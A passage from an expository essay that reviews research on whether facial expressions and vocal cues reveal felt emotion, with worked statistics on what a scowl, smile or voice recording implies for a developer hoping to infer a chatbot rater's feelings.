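The critics accept that faces carry information but doubt that it has to be about feelings. Russell argues that automatically revealing your true emotions to enemies would be harmful, so evolution has probably produced deceptive signs as well as honest ones. In the behavioural ecology view, observers benefit from reading faces because faces help them predict what someone will do next. A scowl can be a useful warning whether or not the person scowling feels angry. The evolutionary argument therefore makes it likely that expressions carry some information,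 but only studies that record both the face and the feeling of the same person can show how often a smile comes with enjoyment.

### Can the theories be reconciled?

The rival theories seem further apart partly because people compare one side's slogans with the other side's data. A theory with 60 expressions of anger is not so different from one that expects anger to look different in different situations. Barrett and Lida still group Ekman, Cowen and Keltner together, because all three look for features that define each emotion. They also complain that scientists in this field regularly mischaracterise each other's hypotheses.

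van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, try to divide the work between basic emotion theory and Barrett's version of constructionism. They use four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about any behaviour: how it works, how it develops in an individual, what it is good for and how it evolved. In their analysis, basic emotion theorists are mainly concerned with how emotions evolved, and constructionists with how they work. Both largely agree on what emotions are good for, namely helping an animal to respond well to its situation. van Heijst and colleagues conclude that the theories explain two different things. Basic emotion theory is about emotion, an evolved pattern of reaction, and constructionism is about feeling, the conscious experience.

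This sensibly narrows the dispute, and it fits Russell's remark that the various accounts of facial movement could conceivably be complementary. But the main disagreement about faces remains, because the two sides still make different predictions about whether angry people tend to share an expression. Van Heijst and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for universal expressions comes mostly from posed or acted faces.

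If emotion and feeling are separate, as proposed, a classifier could correctly detect an evolved reaction in the rater's face and still be wrong about what she feels.

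## How often does a felt emotion show on the face?

To measure how often a feeling shows, researchers have to provoke an emotion in someone, record their face and find out what they felt. Such studies are much rarer than studies that ask people to name the emotions in photographs. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

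In a typical experiment, volunteers watch film clips or look at pictures meant to provoke a particular emotion, then rate how strongly they felt it. Coders or software describe the volunteers' facial movements, usually as action units, and the researchers calculate how well the movements match the ratings. Self-reports depend on people noticing a feeling and putting it into words, but Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measurement that could replace them. When people are angry, for example, their skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

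### Reliability, specificity and generalisability

Barrett and colleagues tested the standard expressions for reliability, specificity and generalisability. Reliability is how often the expected face appears when the emotion is present, so a scowl would be perfectly reliable if people always scowled when angry. Specificity is how far the face is limited to that emotion. A scowl that people also make when confused, concentrating or suffering from indigestion is not specific to anger. Generalisability is whether these patterns hold across studies, situations and populations.

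They graded reliability with thresholds adapted from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. A rate of 70% or more counted as strong evidence, 20% to 40% as weak evidence, and anything lower as no support. Keltner is one of the main semantic space theorists, so constructionists did not invent this standard to make their opponents fail.

On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the rate for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. An earlier analysis in the review found that people made the expected face more often than chance for every emotion it tested except fear.

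Barrett and colleagues list specificity as unknown because most studies don't report how often an expression appears when the emotion is absent. They do describe some clear failures. For example, people can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile when they are not happy. This smile raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners (the 6 + 12 combination), and many people regard it as a sign of real happiness.

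There is little evidence on whether findings about facial expressions generalise across cultures and ages. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional episodes in a small, remote society. The studies from New Guinea, Tanzania and the Trobriand Islands examined how people posed or interpreted facial expressions. Babies would be another good test, because they are too young to hide their feelings out of politeness, but they can't say what they feel. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave seven-month-olds a cookie and then took it away. The babies scowled, and the researchers concluded that they were angry. The same group later decided that such movements showed general distress rather than anger.

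People come much closer to the standard expressions when researchers ask them to pose. In one study, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States heard short scenarios, such as being insulted, and posed the face they would make. The poses for anger, fear and surprise were moderately to strongly consistent with the standard faces. Barrett and colleagues suggest that such poses, like those from New Guinea, may show only people's beliefs about expressions.

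Barrett's Scientific American essay *Darwin Was Wrong* gives the best-known figure in this debate, that people in urban cultures scowl in about 35% of instances of anger. This figure includes partial scowls, so the rate for complete ones must be lower.

### What a scowl is worth

As with the rater's smiles, the developer needs the reverse of the 35% figure, the probability that she is angry when she scowls.

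Suppose, purely for illustration, that she is angry 5% of the time and scowls in 10% of her other moments. In 2,000 moments, she is angry in 100 and scowls in 35 of those. In the other 1,900, she scowls 190 times because she is concentrating, puzzled or squinting at the screen. She scowls 225 times altogether, so a scowl means anger about 16% of the time:

P(anger | scowl) = (0.35 × 0.05) / (0.35 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

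The scowl roughly triples the probability that she is angry, but it doesn't make anger the most likely explanation. Not scowling is even less informative, since it only lowers the probability from 5% to about 3.7%.

Most of the error comes from the 190 scowls without anger. Even if she scowled every time she was angry, a scowl would mean anger only 34% of the time. If she still scowled in 35% of her angry moments but in only 2% of the others, the figure would be 48%. Specificity therefore matters more than reliability in this example, but researchers have mostly failed to measure it.

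The result also depends heavily on the situation. If someone had just insulted her, and the insult alone made her 50% likely to be angry, the same scowl would raise that probability to 78%.

### The dispute over effect sizes

Barrett and colleagues took their averages from early versions of a larger project. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) published the final results in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* as three meta-analyses, which pool the findings of many studies.

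When Durán and Fernández-Dols included only complete expressions in studies that used FACS, the average effect size for co-occurrence was 0.13. It rose to 0.23 when they added partial expressions and other ways of coding faces. The early versions of the paper expressed co-occurrence as a share of emotional episodes. If these figures mean the same thing, people made the full expected face in about one in eight episodes, and at least part of it in a little under a quarter. In the third meta-analysis, the average correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. The correlation was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

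In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had found in personality and social psychology. They also argued that Durán and Fernández-Dols would have found an even stronger link if they had not left some relevant studies out of their main analyses of happiness, including studies of amusement and studies that compared the same person at different moments.

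Both sides can be right, because they are using "reliably" to mean different things. Suppose two raters read the same answer, and one enjoys it more than the other. An observer who sees only their faces bets that the one with the bigger smile enjoyed it more. If enjoyment and smiling are jointly normally distributed with correlation r, the observer wins with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. With no correlation, the observer wins half the time. With a correlation of 0.30, the observer wins about 60% of the time.

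A psychologist who wants to know whether feelings and faces are connected should be impressed by this, since chance would not produce 60% over thousands of pairs. But a developer judging pairs like this one will still be wrong four times in ten. The correlation also says little about how much either rater enjoyed the answer. It accounts for 9% of the variance and reduces the typical error of a prediction by only about 5%. Social psychologists rarely use their effects to diagnose individuals, so an effect can be large by their standards and still be too small for that purpose.

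### Amusement and the other emotions

Witkower and colleagues have a good point about the studies of amusement. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviewed laboratory experiments one emotion at a time and found that the link between feeling and facial expression was far stronger for amusement than for any other emotion.

Reisenzein and colleagues also separated different ways of measuring coherence between feelings and expressions. Many studies correlate the two across people, to see whether those who report more amusement also smile more. That mixes up what people feel with how expressive they are, since someone with a naturally still face may enjoy a joke more than someone who laughs at it. A correlation within one person avoids this by comparing her stronger and weaker reactions, and they consider it the most informative measure.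 They also collected the share of people who showed all or part of the expected expression when they had the emotion.

These are the ranges in the studies that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed:

| Emotion | Showed at least part of the expected face | Average correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57% to 100% | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Other positive emotions | no figures | 0.04 to 0.36 |
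| Surprise | usually under 40% | 0.46 (one study) |
| Disgust | 11% to 37% | 0.04 to 0.35 |
| Sadness | no figures | 0.10 to 0.74 |
| Anger | 4% (one study) | 0.19 (one study) |
| Fear | 6% to 33% | 0.06 to 0.11 |

The disgust range leaves out one study that also counted lowered brows as disgust and found rates of 67% and 79%. The high figure for sadness comes from a film that showed a woman crying, so some viewers may simply have been copying her face.

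How often people showed the expected expression varied widely between experiments. In one, volunteers left the laboratory and unexpectedly found themselves in a strange new room, but only 21% to 33% showed any given component of the surprise expression. In another, an accomplice of the experimenters cheated schoolchildren out of a prize, and on average only 4% of the children made an angry face. But everyone gave a Duchenne smile to an experimenter who clowned around.

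Basic emotion theorists might explain the low figures by saying that the emotions were too weak to show or that people were hiding them. Reisenzein and colleagues think both explanations account for some cases but not for the general pattern. If weak emotions were the problem, coherence should increase as feelings get stronger. It did for amusement, but not for surprise or sadness. Coherence was also no higher when measured with electrodes that detect muscle activity too slight to see.

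Coherence between felt emotion and facial expression was usually low even when people were alone, except for amusement, so they don't seem to have been hiding their feelings from others. They also tended to smile more at funny things when they had company, especially a friend, and the presence of others made no difference to expressions of surprise.

Basic emotion theory could still be correct if emotions show on the face only when some further condition is met. Reisenzein and colleagues call this condition "factor X". When they wrote, researchers had looked for it only for surprise and had not found it. But the rival theories didn't explain the full pattern of results either, which may be why many researchers have kept basic emotion theory despite its weak support.

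These results suggest that a classifier might track the rater's amusement fairly well. If her smiles correlate with her amusement at 0.6 to 0.7, the bigger of two smiles would go with the greater amusement roughly 70% to 75% of the time. But a chatbot's answer can be amusing because it is witty or because it is absurdly wrong, so her amusement wouldn't reliably indicate a good answer. Pleasure at a good answer probably belongs with the other positive emotions, for which the link between face and feeling is much weaker.

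### Predicting feelings from webcam recordings

The largest test of coherence is by Cowen and colleagues, who named their database BRAVE. They recruited 1,332 people online, mostly from North America and Europe, for a survey in English, and another 61 people in Japan. Participants watched videos of scenes such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. After each video, most of them picked the emotions they had felt from a list of 34 and rated the strength of each from 1 to 100.

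To describe each reaction numerically, the researchers split the recordings into two-second clips and had two people judge which of 42 emotions the person in each clip was feeling. A neural network also scored the faces for 30 labels learned from observers' judgements. Together these gave 102 numbers per recording. The researchers then trained a linear regression to predict the average feelings each video evoked, and tested it on videos left out of the training. So the study mainly shows how well perceived emotion predicts self-report.

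It predicted average feelings very well. Predicted and reported feelings correlated at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With all the countries combined, the correlations for amusement, disgust, joy and surprise were above 0.9. The researchers corrected for the random error that comes from having only a few viewers per video, so these are estimates for large samples.

The faces predicted 12 dimensions of feeling, twice as many as the traditional six emotions. This strongly supports the semantic space theorists' view that older studies missed much of what faces can convey. But sadness and anger shared one dimension, and joy and relief shared another, so even the average faces didn't separate every emotion that people reported.

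With a recording of only one person per video, the correlations fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. The researchers compared predictions from one viewer's face with what other viewers had reported, so these figures don't measure how accurately one person's own feelings can be read. The 0.26 describes how well one American's face indicates what Americans in general felt about a video.

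Cowen and colleagues also predicted people's reports from their own faces. About 70% of the variance that expressions explained was specific to the individual, meaning that other people's reactions to the same video did not account for it. This suggests that a person's face contains information about their own reaction as well as the typical one. But the 70% is a share of what the faces explained, not of everything people felt. Cowen and colleagues say it is still hard to tell how accurately a face predicts one person's experience, because they could not estimate how reliable each person's self-report was.

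### Why averages work better

Averaging helps because individual quirks tend to cancel out. One viewer is expressionless, another is smiling at a text message, and a third has seen the video before. Cowen and colleagues give a formula for the improvement. If one person's expression captures a share s of the relevant variance in the average expression, then N people capture

Ns / (1 + (N − 1)s)

With s at 0.145 for American and 0.031 for Japanese viewers, ten Americans would capture 63% and ten Japanese viewers 24%. It would take about 53 Japanese viewers to match the ten Americans.

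A developer could use this to compare two chatbot answers. Smiles averaged over many readers can be quite good for judging which answer people enjoy more, even if they are nearly useless for judging one reader. Suppose people enjoy answer A more than answer B by half a standard deviation, and enjoyment correlates with smiling at 0.30. One reader of A will smile more than one reader of B only about 54% of the time. With 100 readers for each answer, the average smile will be bigger for A about 86% of the time, and with 400 readers for each, about 98%.

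This calculation assumes that only enjoyment makes people smile more at one answer than at the other. Averaging over more readers reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. If answer B contains a ridiculous mistake that makes everyone laugh, extra readers will only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### How far to trust the BRAVE figures

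Cowen and colleagues told participants to be expressive because some people in a pilot study said they had held back. That is a reasonable way to find out what faces can convey, but it probably makes the link between feeling and expression stronger than in ordinary life. The rater gets no such instruction, and if her employer gave her one, she would partly be performing for the camera.

Some of the paper's authors are affiliated with Google or with Hume AI, a New York company that develops software for measuring emotional expression. Companies of this kind benefit if faces turn out to be informative, so a replication by people with no such interest would be useful. But the paper openly reports its weak results for individuals, which a company selling emotion readings would least like to publish.

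The Japanese results also come from only 61 people, who watched an average of 274 videos each. The 0.80 is therefore less certain than it looks, because a few unusual faces could have influenced the result for a large share of the videos.

A model trained on American reactions failed on Japanese ones, with a correlation of 0.01. When the researchers rescaled the expressions in each country to have the same average and spread, the correlation rose to 0.67. Japanese viewers seem to have made largely the same faces as Americans, but less intensely, which fits well with Ekman's idea of display rules. A developer who ignored this difference might conclude that Japanese users felt very little.

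### Joy, anxiety and sadness in Korea

A more recent study, *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), analysed data from 148 healthy Korean adults who sat alone at a laptop and watched clips from comedy shows, news broadcasts and YouTube. The researchers told them to experience the emotions naturally while a webcam recorded them. Twice during the session, the participants looked at screenshots of the clips and rated how much joy, sadness, disgust and fear or anxiety they had felt.

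Choi and colleagues used commercial software to score the faces. For joy, they used the software's joy score. For anxiety and sadness, they used whichever of its sadness, fear and disgust scores was highest at each moment, partly because the software's ratings matched a human rater's better on whether a face was positive or negative than on which negative emotion it showed.

People who reported more joy also tended to show more of it, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation was 0.28 for anxiety. For sadness it was 0.14, which was too small to distinguish from chance. In the anxiety clips, the link was clear for men (0.31) but not for women (0.11).

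The sadness clips made people sad. The typical participant rated their sadness at more than 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. Yet the software's median score for negative expressions was 0.18 on the study's logarithmic scale, almost the same as the 0.17 for neutral clips, such as footage of a shopping street.

Their faces may have changed without the software detecting it. Choi and colleagues suggest that sad expressions may be too faint for such programs to detect, and that more personal material might produce stronger ones. But a company using similar software would have the same problem, and would also have to deal with faces that the researchers could exclude. The researchers dropped seven people with abnormally high scores. When they checked the high scores, they found that the software had mistaken some people's eyebrow shape or make-up for sadness and naturally large eyes for fear.

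All these correlations are across people, so they reflect differences in how expressive people are as well as in what they feel. The women in the study smiled more than the men at the joyful clips, although the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much joy they reported. A system that compared a man and a woman by their smiles could easily rate the woman as happier even if they felt the same. Comparing each person with their own usual expressions might reduce this error, but this study can't show by how much.

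### Smiling while talking about anger

In most of these experiments, people watched something alone. Marx, Sachs and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, recorded people in conversation. They paired 104 participants in Munich and connected each pair by video call from separate rooms. Each person talked about a recent experience that had made them angry, one that had made them happy and one that had made them sad, for up to two minutes each. After each story, both people rated how much anger, joy and sadness they had felt during it.

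Software classified the speakers' faces 30 times a second. While they talked about something that had made them angry, it detected joy in 63% of the video frames and anger in less than 1%. While they talked about something happy, it detected joy in 64%. Yet the speakers' own ratings of their joy, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 2.6 during the angry story and 4.3 during the happy one. The amount of smiling therefore indicated almost nothing about which story a speaker was telling.

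The smiling speakers rated their anger at only 2.5 on average, slightly below their joy, so we can't conclude that they were hiding strong anger. Talking about an annoying experience evidently felt different from having it, and some may have enjoyed telling a story about a terrible landlord. Speech also moves the mouth, which may cause errors in this kind of software. But when speakers told sad stories, they reported more sadness than joy (3.1 against 2.0), and the software still detected joy in 51% of frames and sadness in less than 0.5%.

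The most likely explanation is that people smile to be friendly, particularly when talking to someone new. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar pattern in two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other gave a Duchenne smile. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winners said they were.

A rater who reads a chatbot's answers in silence is more like the Korean participants watching videos alone. If she talks to the chatbot aloud, she may smile at it out of politeness, as the speakers in Munich probably did with each other.

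## Does the voice reveal felt emotion better than the face does?

If the rater talks to the chatbot instead of typing, the developer can record her voice as well as her face. People judge others' feelings only slightly more accurately, if at all, when they hear them without seeing them. *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, 2017) reported five experiments with 1,772 people, who were more accurate with the voice alone than when they could also see the person. A reanalysis of the same data, *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), found the advantage too small to matter in practice. Kraus's supplement, using a different measure of accuracy, shows no significant difference in three of the experiments.

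Listeners hear both a speaker's words and tone of voice, which carry different information about feelings. In studies that have separated the two, the words usually carry more information.

### Pitch, loudness and words

The larynx produces the sound of the voice, and the tongue, lips and jaw shape it into words. *Beyond speech* (2023) infers that changes at the larynx are best suited to conveying affect, while the shaping mainly conveys meaning.

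Researchers measure the voice's pitch, its loudness (the energy of the sound), the speed of speech and its pauses, and voice quality. Measures of voice quality include the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which is high for a clear voice and low for a raspy or breathy one. Older classifiers worked directly from such numbers. In *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech*, Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2009) took 37 measurements from each voiced stretch of a clip and kept the mean, minimum and maximum of each. They added six measurements of the whole clip, such as speech rate, for a total of 117 numbers.

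These measurements suit perceived arousal well, because people's voices tend to get louder and higher when they are excited, whether they have won a prize or hurt themselves. For the same reason, the measurements are less good at separating pleasant from unpleasant states. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2021) reported that listeners who heard very intense vocalisations could tell how aroused the person was, but not whether the emotion was pleasant. The words alone usually make this clear, as with "we won" and "they've cancelled it".

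*Combining Semantic and Acoustic Features for Valence and Arousal Recognition in Speech* (2012) found the same division in software: words gave better estimates of valence, and sound gave better estimates of arousal. This division mostly holds for modern networks too. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested several on MuSE, the speech corpus with both self-reports and observer labels. Against the observers' arousal labels, a network given the audio had a concordance of 0.48, while one given the transcript had 0.11. For valence, the transcript network scored higher, at 0.62 against 0.42. On podcasts, however, the audio network was slightly better even for valence, perhaps because large speech encoders pick up some of the words.

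### Laughs, sighs and gasps

Some of basic emotion theory's best evidence about the voice comes from vocal bursts, which are wordless sounds such as laughs, sighs, groans and gasps. In *Speak or shout?*, listeners needed about 417 milliseconds to recognise an emotion from a vocal burst, but 765 milliseconds from the tone of speech in their own language. The paper describes spontaneous bursts as older, more reflexive and less controlled than speech, and as accompanied by changes in the body. If that is right, a spontaneous laugh should reveal more about what someone feels than a cheerful tone does.

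According to *The expression of awe* (Keltner and Monroy, 2026), researchers usually collect these sounds by describing a situation, such as seeing a large waterfall for the first time, and asking people to express the emotion with a brief sound. In one study, people in Western Europe, East Asia and Southeast Asia read or heard descriptions of situations and chose which of four such sounds fitted each one. They made the expected choice 79% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. All four sounds had the same valence, so people could not succeed just by telling pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones, the strategy critics say explains some of the results for faces. They could still have worked out some answers by elimination.

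Semantic space theorists have collected many more bursts. Cowen, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping 24 emotions conveyed by brief human vocalization*, played 2,032 laboratory recordings to listeners in the United States and concluded that the sounds convey at least 24 kinds of emotion. Their supplement, *Mapping vocal emotion*, shows that on average 43% to 49% of listeners chose the most popular of 30 labels, which is a lot of agreement for such a long list.

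All of this evidence concerns perceived emotion. Like the studies of photographs, it doesn't show how often people who feel awe gasp, or how often people gasp for other reasons. In the supplement, for example, some volunteers made sounds spontaneously during the sessions, including laughter at how extreme a sad scenario was, and the researchers could not say with confidence which scenario had led to which sound. Keltner and Monroy acknowledge that there is little evidence linking the spontaneous experience of awe to expressive behaviour.

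Vocal bursts are also subject to social control. *Vocal display rules in everyday life* describes a study in four countries in which people considered laughs and sighs more appropriate than groans, moans and growls. They also considered vocal bursts in general more appropriate in private or with people they knew well. A rater might groan at a bad answer when working from home but stay quiet in an office.

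### Speakers against listeners

Researchers need the speaker's own account to find out whether listeners are right. In *The expression and perception of emotions*, Busso and Narayanan (2008) noted that the field commonly assumed listeners hear roughly the emotion a speaker means to convey. They tested this on IEMOCAP, a corpus of ten actors performing in pairs. Six of the actors later watched their improvised scenes and labelled their own emotions with the same tools as the outside listeners.

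The actors and listeners disagreed on categories. Adding an actor's labels to those of the listeners lowered agreement (kappa) by 0.022 on average, while adding another listener's labels raised it by 0.009. The actors also chose "other" and typed in their own words, such as "irritation" or "shocked", for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the listeners. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of written customer-service conversations, found a similar pattern. Participants sometimes reported that no label on the list fitted their own message, but the outside annotators never did. Agreement between participants and annotators was only about 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

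On the numerical scales, however, the actors agreed with other raters about as closely as the listeners did. Busso and Narayanan compared each person's scores with the average of the other two people who had rated the same turn. For valence, the correlation was 0.80 for the actors and 0.79 for the listeners. For arousal, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. This agreement offers only limited support for observer labels, because actors are trained to make an audience see what they intend, and these actors were judging a performance they had just watched.

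Instead of actors, Truong and colleagues recorded 28 people playing the shooting game *Unreal Tournament*, each with a friend they had brought as a teammate. The researchers arranged surprises such as sudden deaths in the game and faulty controls. Afterwards, the players watched the recordings and, every ten seconds, rated how they had felt. Three observers rated each of 2,400 clips of the players' speech. The players' ratings correlated with the observers' average at only 0.33 for arousal and 0.41 for valence.

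The researchers then trained one set of models on the players' ratings and another on the observers', using the same acoustic measurements. Each was tested on speakers it had not heard before:

| Correlation with | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' ratings | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Players' own ratings | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Part of this gap probably comes from noise in the ratings. Each player rated alone and could not pause the recording, while averaging three observers' ratings reduces their individual errors. In a later article, *Speech-based recognition of self-reported and observed emotion in a dimensional space*, Truong, van Leeuwen and de Jong also gave the models the spoken words. Self-reported emotion was still much harder to recognise, and they confirmed that averaging over several observers improves performance. So a model can score higher on observer labels partly because those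 labels are less noisy, even if the voice contains just as much information about the feeling.

### How concordance works

El-Tawil and colleagues report all their results as concordance scores, which are easier to understand with an example. Suppose four speakers rate their own valence at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The predictions rise evenly with the ratings, so the ordinary correlation is 1, even though the model rates the unhappiest speaker as neutral.

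The speakers' ratings have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. The predictions have a mean of 0.65 and a variance of 0.0125, and the covariance of the two (rσₓσᵧ in the formula given earlier) is 0.025. The concordance is therefore:

2 × 0.025 / (0.05 + 0.0125 + 0.15²) = 0.05 / 0.085 ≈ 0.59

The model's predictions are too high on average and too close together, which lowers its concordance score. Concordance is never further from zero than the ordinary correlation, and it always has the same sign. A model with low concordance can therefore have a somewhat better correlation, but not a positive one if its concordance is negative.

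### From podcasts to speakers' own reports

El-Tawil and colleagues asked whether models trained on observer labels can predict what speakers report about themselves. They trained an audio network and two text networks on listeners' labels for part of an earlier, 151,654-clip release of MSP-Podcast. They then tested the networks on IEMOCAP and MuSE, the only audio corpora they knew of with self-reports on numerical scales. MuSE contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each, and the speakers rated their arousal and valence immediately after each one.

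The table gives the concordance for the audio network and for Longformer, one of the text networks. The researchers used short segments for the observers' labels in MuSE and whole monologues for the speakers' ratings.

| Corpus and scale | Network | Observers' labels | Speakers' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | Audio | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, arousal | Text | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| MuSE, valence | Audio | 0.42 | 0.26 |
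| MuSE, valence | Text | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | Audio | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | Text | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | Audio | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | Text | 0.41 | 0.39 |

On MuSE, the audio network's skill at predicting arousal disappears when its predictions are compared with the speakers' own ratings. When the researchers averaged the human observers' labels over each monologue and compared them with the speakers' ratings, the concordance was −0.18 for arousal and 0.35 for valence. Differences in how people used the scale can't explain the negative figure for arousal. A network that reproduced the observers' labels perfectly would therefore also have failed on arousal, and the text network's 0.32 for valence is close to the 0.35 that such a network would achieve.

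The audio network's valence score is also unstable. It fell from 0.26 to 0.12 when the researchers fed the network short segments and averaged its predictions. Further training on the actors' self-reports from IEMOCAP reduced the audio network's valence score on MuSE to 0.04, though it raised Longformer's slightly, to 0.34. The researchers suspect that what the audio network learned from acted speech does not carry over to natural speech.

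### Why the actors are easier to read

The IEMOCAP results alone could lead a developer to overestimate how well observer labels can replace self-reports. In that corpus, observers and speakers had a concordance of 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. El-Tawil and colleagues think agreement was this high because the actors rated themselves after watching their recordings, whereas the MuSE speakers rated how they felt at the time.

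Someone who rates her feelings while watching a video of herself sees and hears what an observer does, so she may judge by her expression instead of what she felt. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (2020) acknowledges this problem. After a debate, its participants watched videos of themselves and rated their feelings, and the experimenters told them to report what they had felt rather than what their faces showed. It is hard to know how well people can follow that instruction.

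Watching the recording can't be the whole explanation, because the video-game players did that too and still disagreed with their observers. They also saw the game again, which may have reminded them of what they had felt. But acting probably matters too. An actor who improvises an angry scene intends to convey anger, and she may partly be reporting that intention when she later rates the scene. MuSE is probably a better guide to the rater's case, because she isn't acting.

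### When the subject matters to the speaker

El-Tawil and colleagues also found that the models did much better under one condition. They had gpt-oss-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, score each transcript from 1 to 5 for how personally significant the content was to the speaker. The prompt's criteria included whether the events were real or hypothetical and whether they concerned the speaker or someone else. The same model then predicted the speaker's valence from the transcript, without special training.

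For content with the highest significance score, its concordance with the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. At the next level down, it was 0.49 and 0.65. For content scored 1 or 2, it was near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP. The researchers left arousal out of this analysis because it remained so unreliable.

A score of 0.8 is remarkably high for individual speakers, and people plausibly show more of what they feel when they talk about a divorce than about something routine. But the significance scores came from a language model rather than the speakers, and the researchers checked only a random tenth of them for obvious errors. The model may have rated transcripts as deeply personal simply because they made the speaker's feelings obvious, which would also make valence easier for the same model to predict.

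A wider spread of feelings may also inflate the score. Suppose a model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of one point. If the speakers' true valence has a standard deviation of half a point, the concordance will be 0.33, but if it has a standard deviation of two points, the same size of error will give a concordance of 0.89. Significant stories could well include both the happiest and the saddest ones. El-Tawil and colleagues report that significance was almost uncorrelated with valence, but this doesn't rule out a wider spread, because very happy and very sad stories would cancel out in such a correlation. A better test would be to ask speakers how much the subject mattered to them and report the size of the errors at each level of importance.

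### Training on self-reports

If observer labels are the weak point, engineers could train models on self-reports instead. *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12,285 phone recordings from 934 students in the United States. Several times a day, the students rated how content and sad they felt and how much energy they had, then recorded a short description of their situation, thoughts and feelings. The researchers tested their models on students whose data they had not used in training.

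| Information given to the model | Contentment | Sadness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything combined | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Transcript, encoded by a language model | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Pitch, loudness, rhythm and similar measures | 0.15 | no usable prediction | 0.11 |

These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the predictions with the order of the self-reports. By the formula used earlier for two raters' smiles, predictions with a correlation of 0.37 would identify the more content of two students about 62% of the time, and predictions from the acoustic measures alone would do so about 55%. Adding the sound to the words improved the predictions very little. Phone microphones and background noise may have degraded some of the acoustic information, and the instructions to talk about feelings favoured the words. Yet hiding explicit emotion words such as "happy" lowered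 the transcript model's correlations by only 0.02 to 0.04.

The result for energy seems to contradict the near-zero arousal scores on MuSE. The most obvious difference is that Koch and colleagues trained their models on self-reports, so the models could learn cues that observers miss or misread. The researchers also suspect that their measure of "energy" partly captured feeling good, since students who reported more energy tended to report more contentment. The model may therefore have predicted some of the students' "arousal" from pleasant words.

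Most of these figures come from comparing different people, some of whom speak quietly whatever their mood. In *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, Li, Maddala and colleagues (2026) compared students with themselves over more than two months. When students chose more negative emojis to describe their mood, they tended to speak more quietly and at a lower pitch than usual. The effects were small. For average pitch, the odds ratio was 0.80, which means that a student with a 50% chance of reporting a more negative mood at one pitch would have about a 44% chance at a pitch one standard deviation higher.

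On these numbers, the voice isn't clearly better than the face at revealing felt emotion. The Korean viewers' faces correlated with joy more strongly than voices correlated with contentment in Koch and colleagues' study, but the correlation for sadness was weaker for faces than for voices. However, the Korean viewers were silently watching videos, while Koch and colleagues' participants were describing their day, and neither situation is much like rating a chatbot aloud. A rater who is checking computer code will mostly talk about the code, which matters little to her personally. On MuSE, predictions of valence were nearly useless for content of that kind. Koch and colleagues recommend comparing diary-style speech with task-oriented dialogue, and a developer would need that comparison before expecting even their modest correlations from the rater's voice.

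## Do context, bodily signals or knowledge of the person improve the reading?

Context, bodily signals and knowledge of the person can all improve a system's predictions, but often by indicating what most people would feel in that situation rather than what this person feels. When people judge each other's feelings, they usually know what has just happened, and often they know the person. The weak results so far might therefore only mean that researchers gave their systems too little information. A developer could let the system see the chatbot's answer as well as the rater, put a sensor on the rater's wrist, or spend a few weeks learning how she usually looks.

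### How context changes the meaning of a face

*Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) begins with a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Without that context, she seems to be screaming in terror.

Nobody disputes that context affects how people interpret a face. Barrett argues that the emotional meaning of a facial movement is relational, meaning that it depends entirely on the other signals that occur with it. She criticises the view that a movement has a built-in meaning that context merely adjusts. In that view, a wrinkled nose normally means disgust, for example, but may express anger if the person's fists are clenched.

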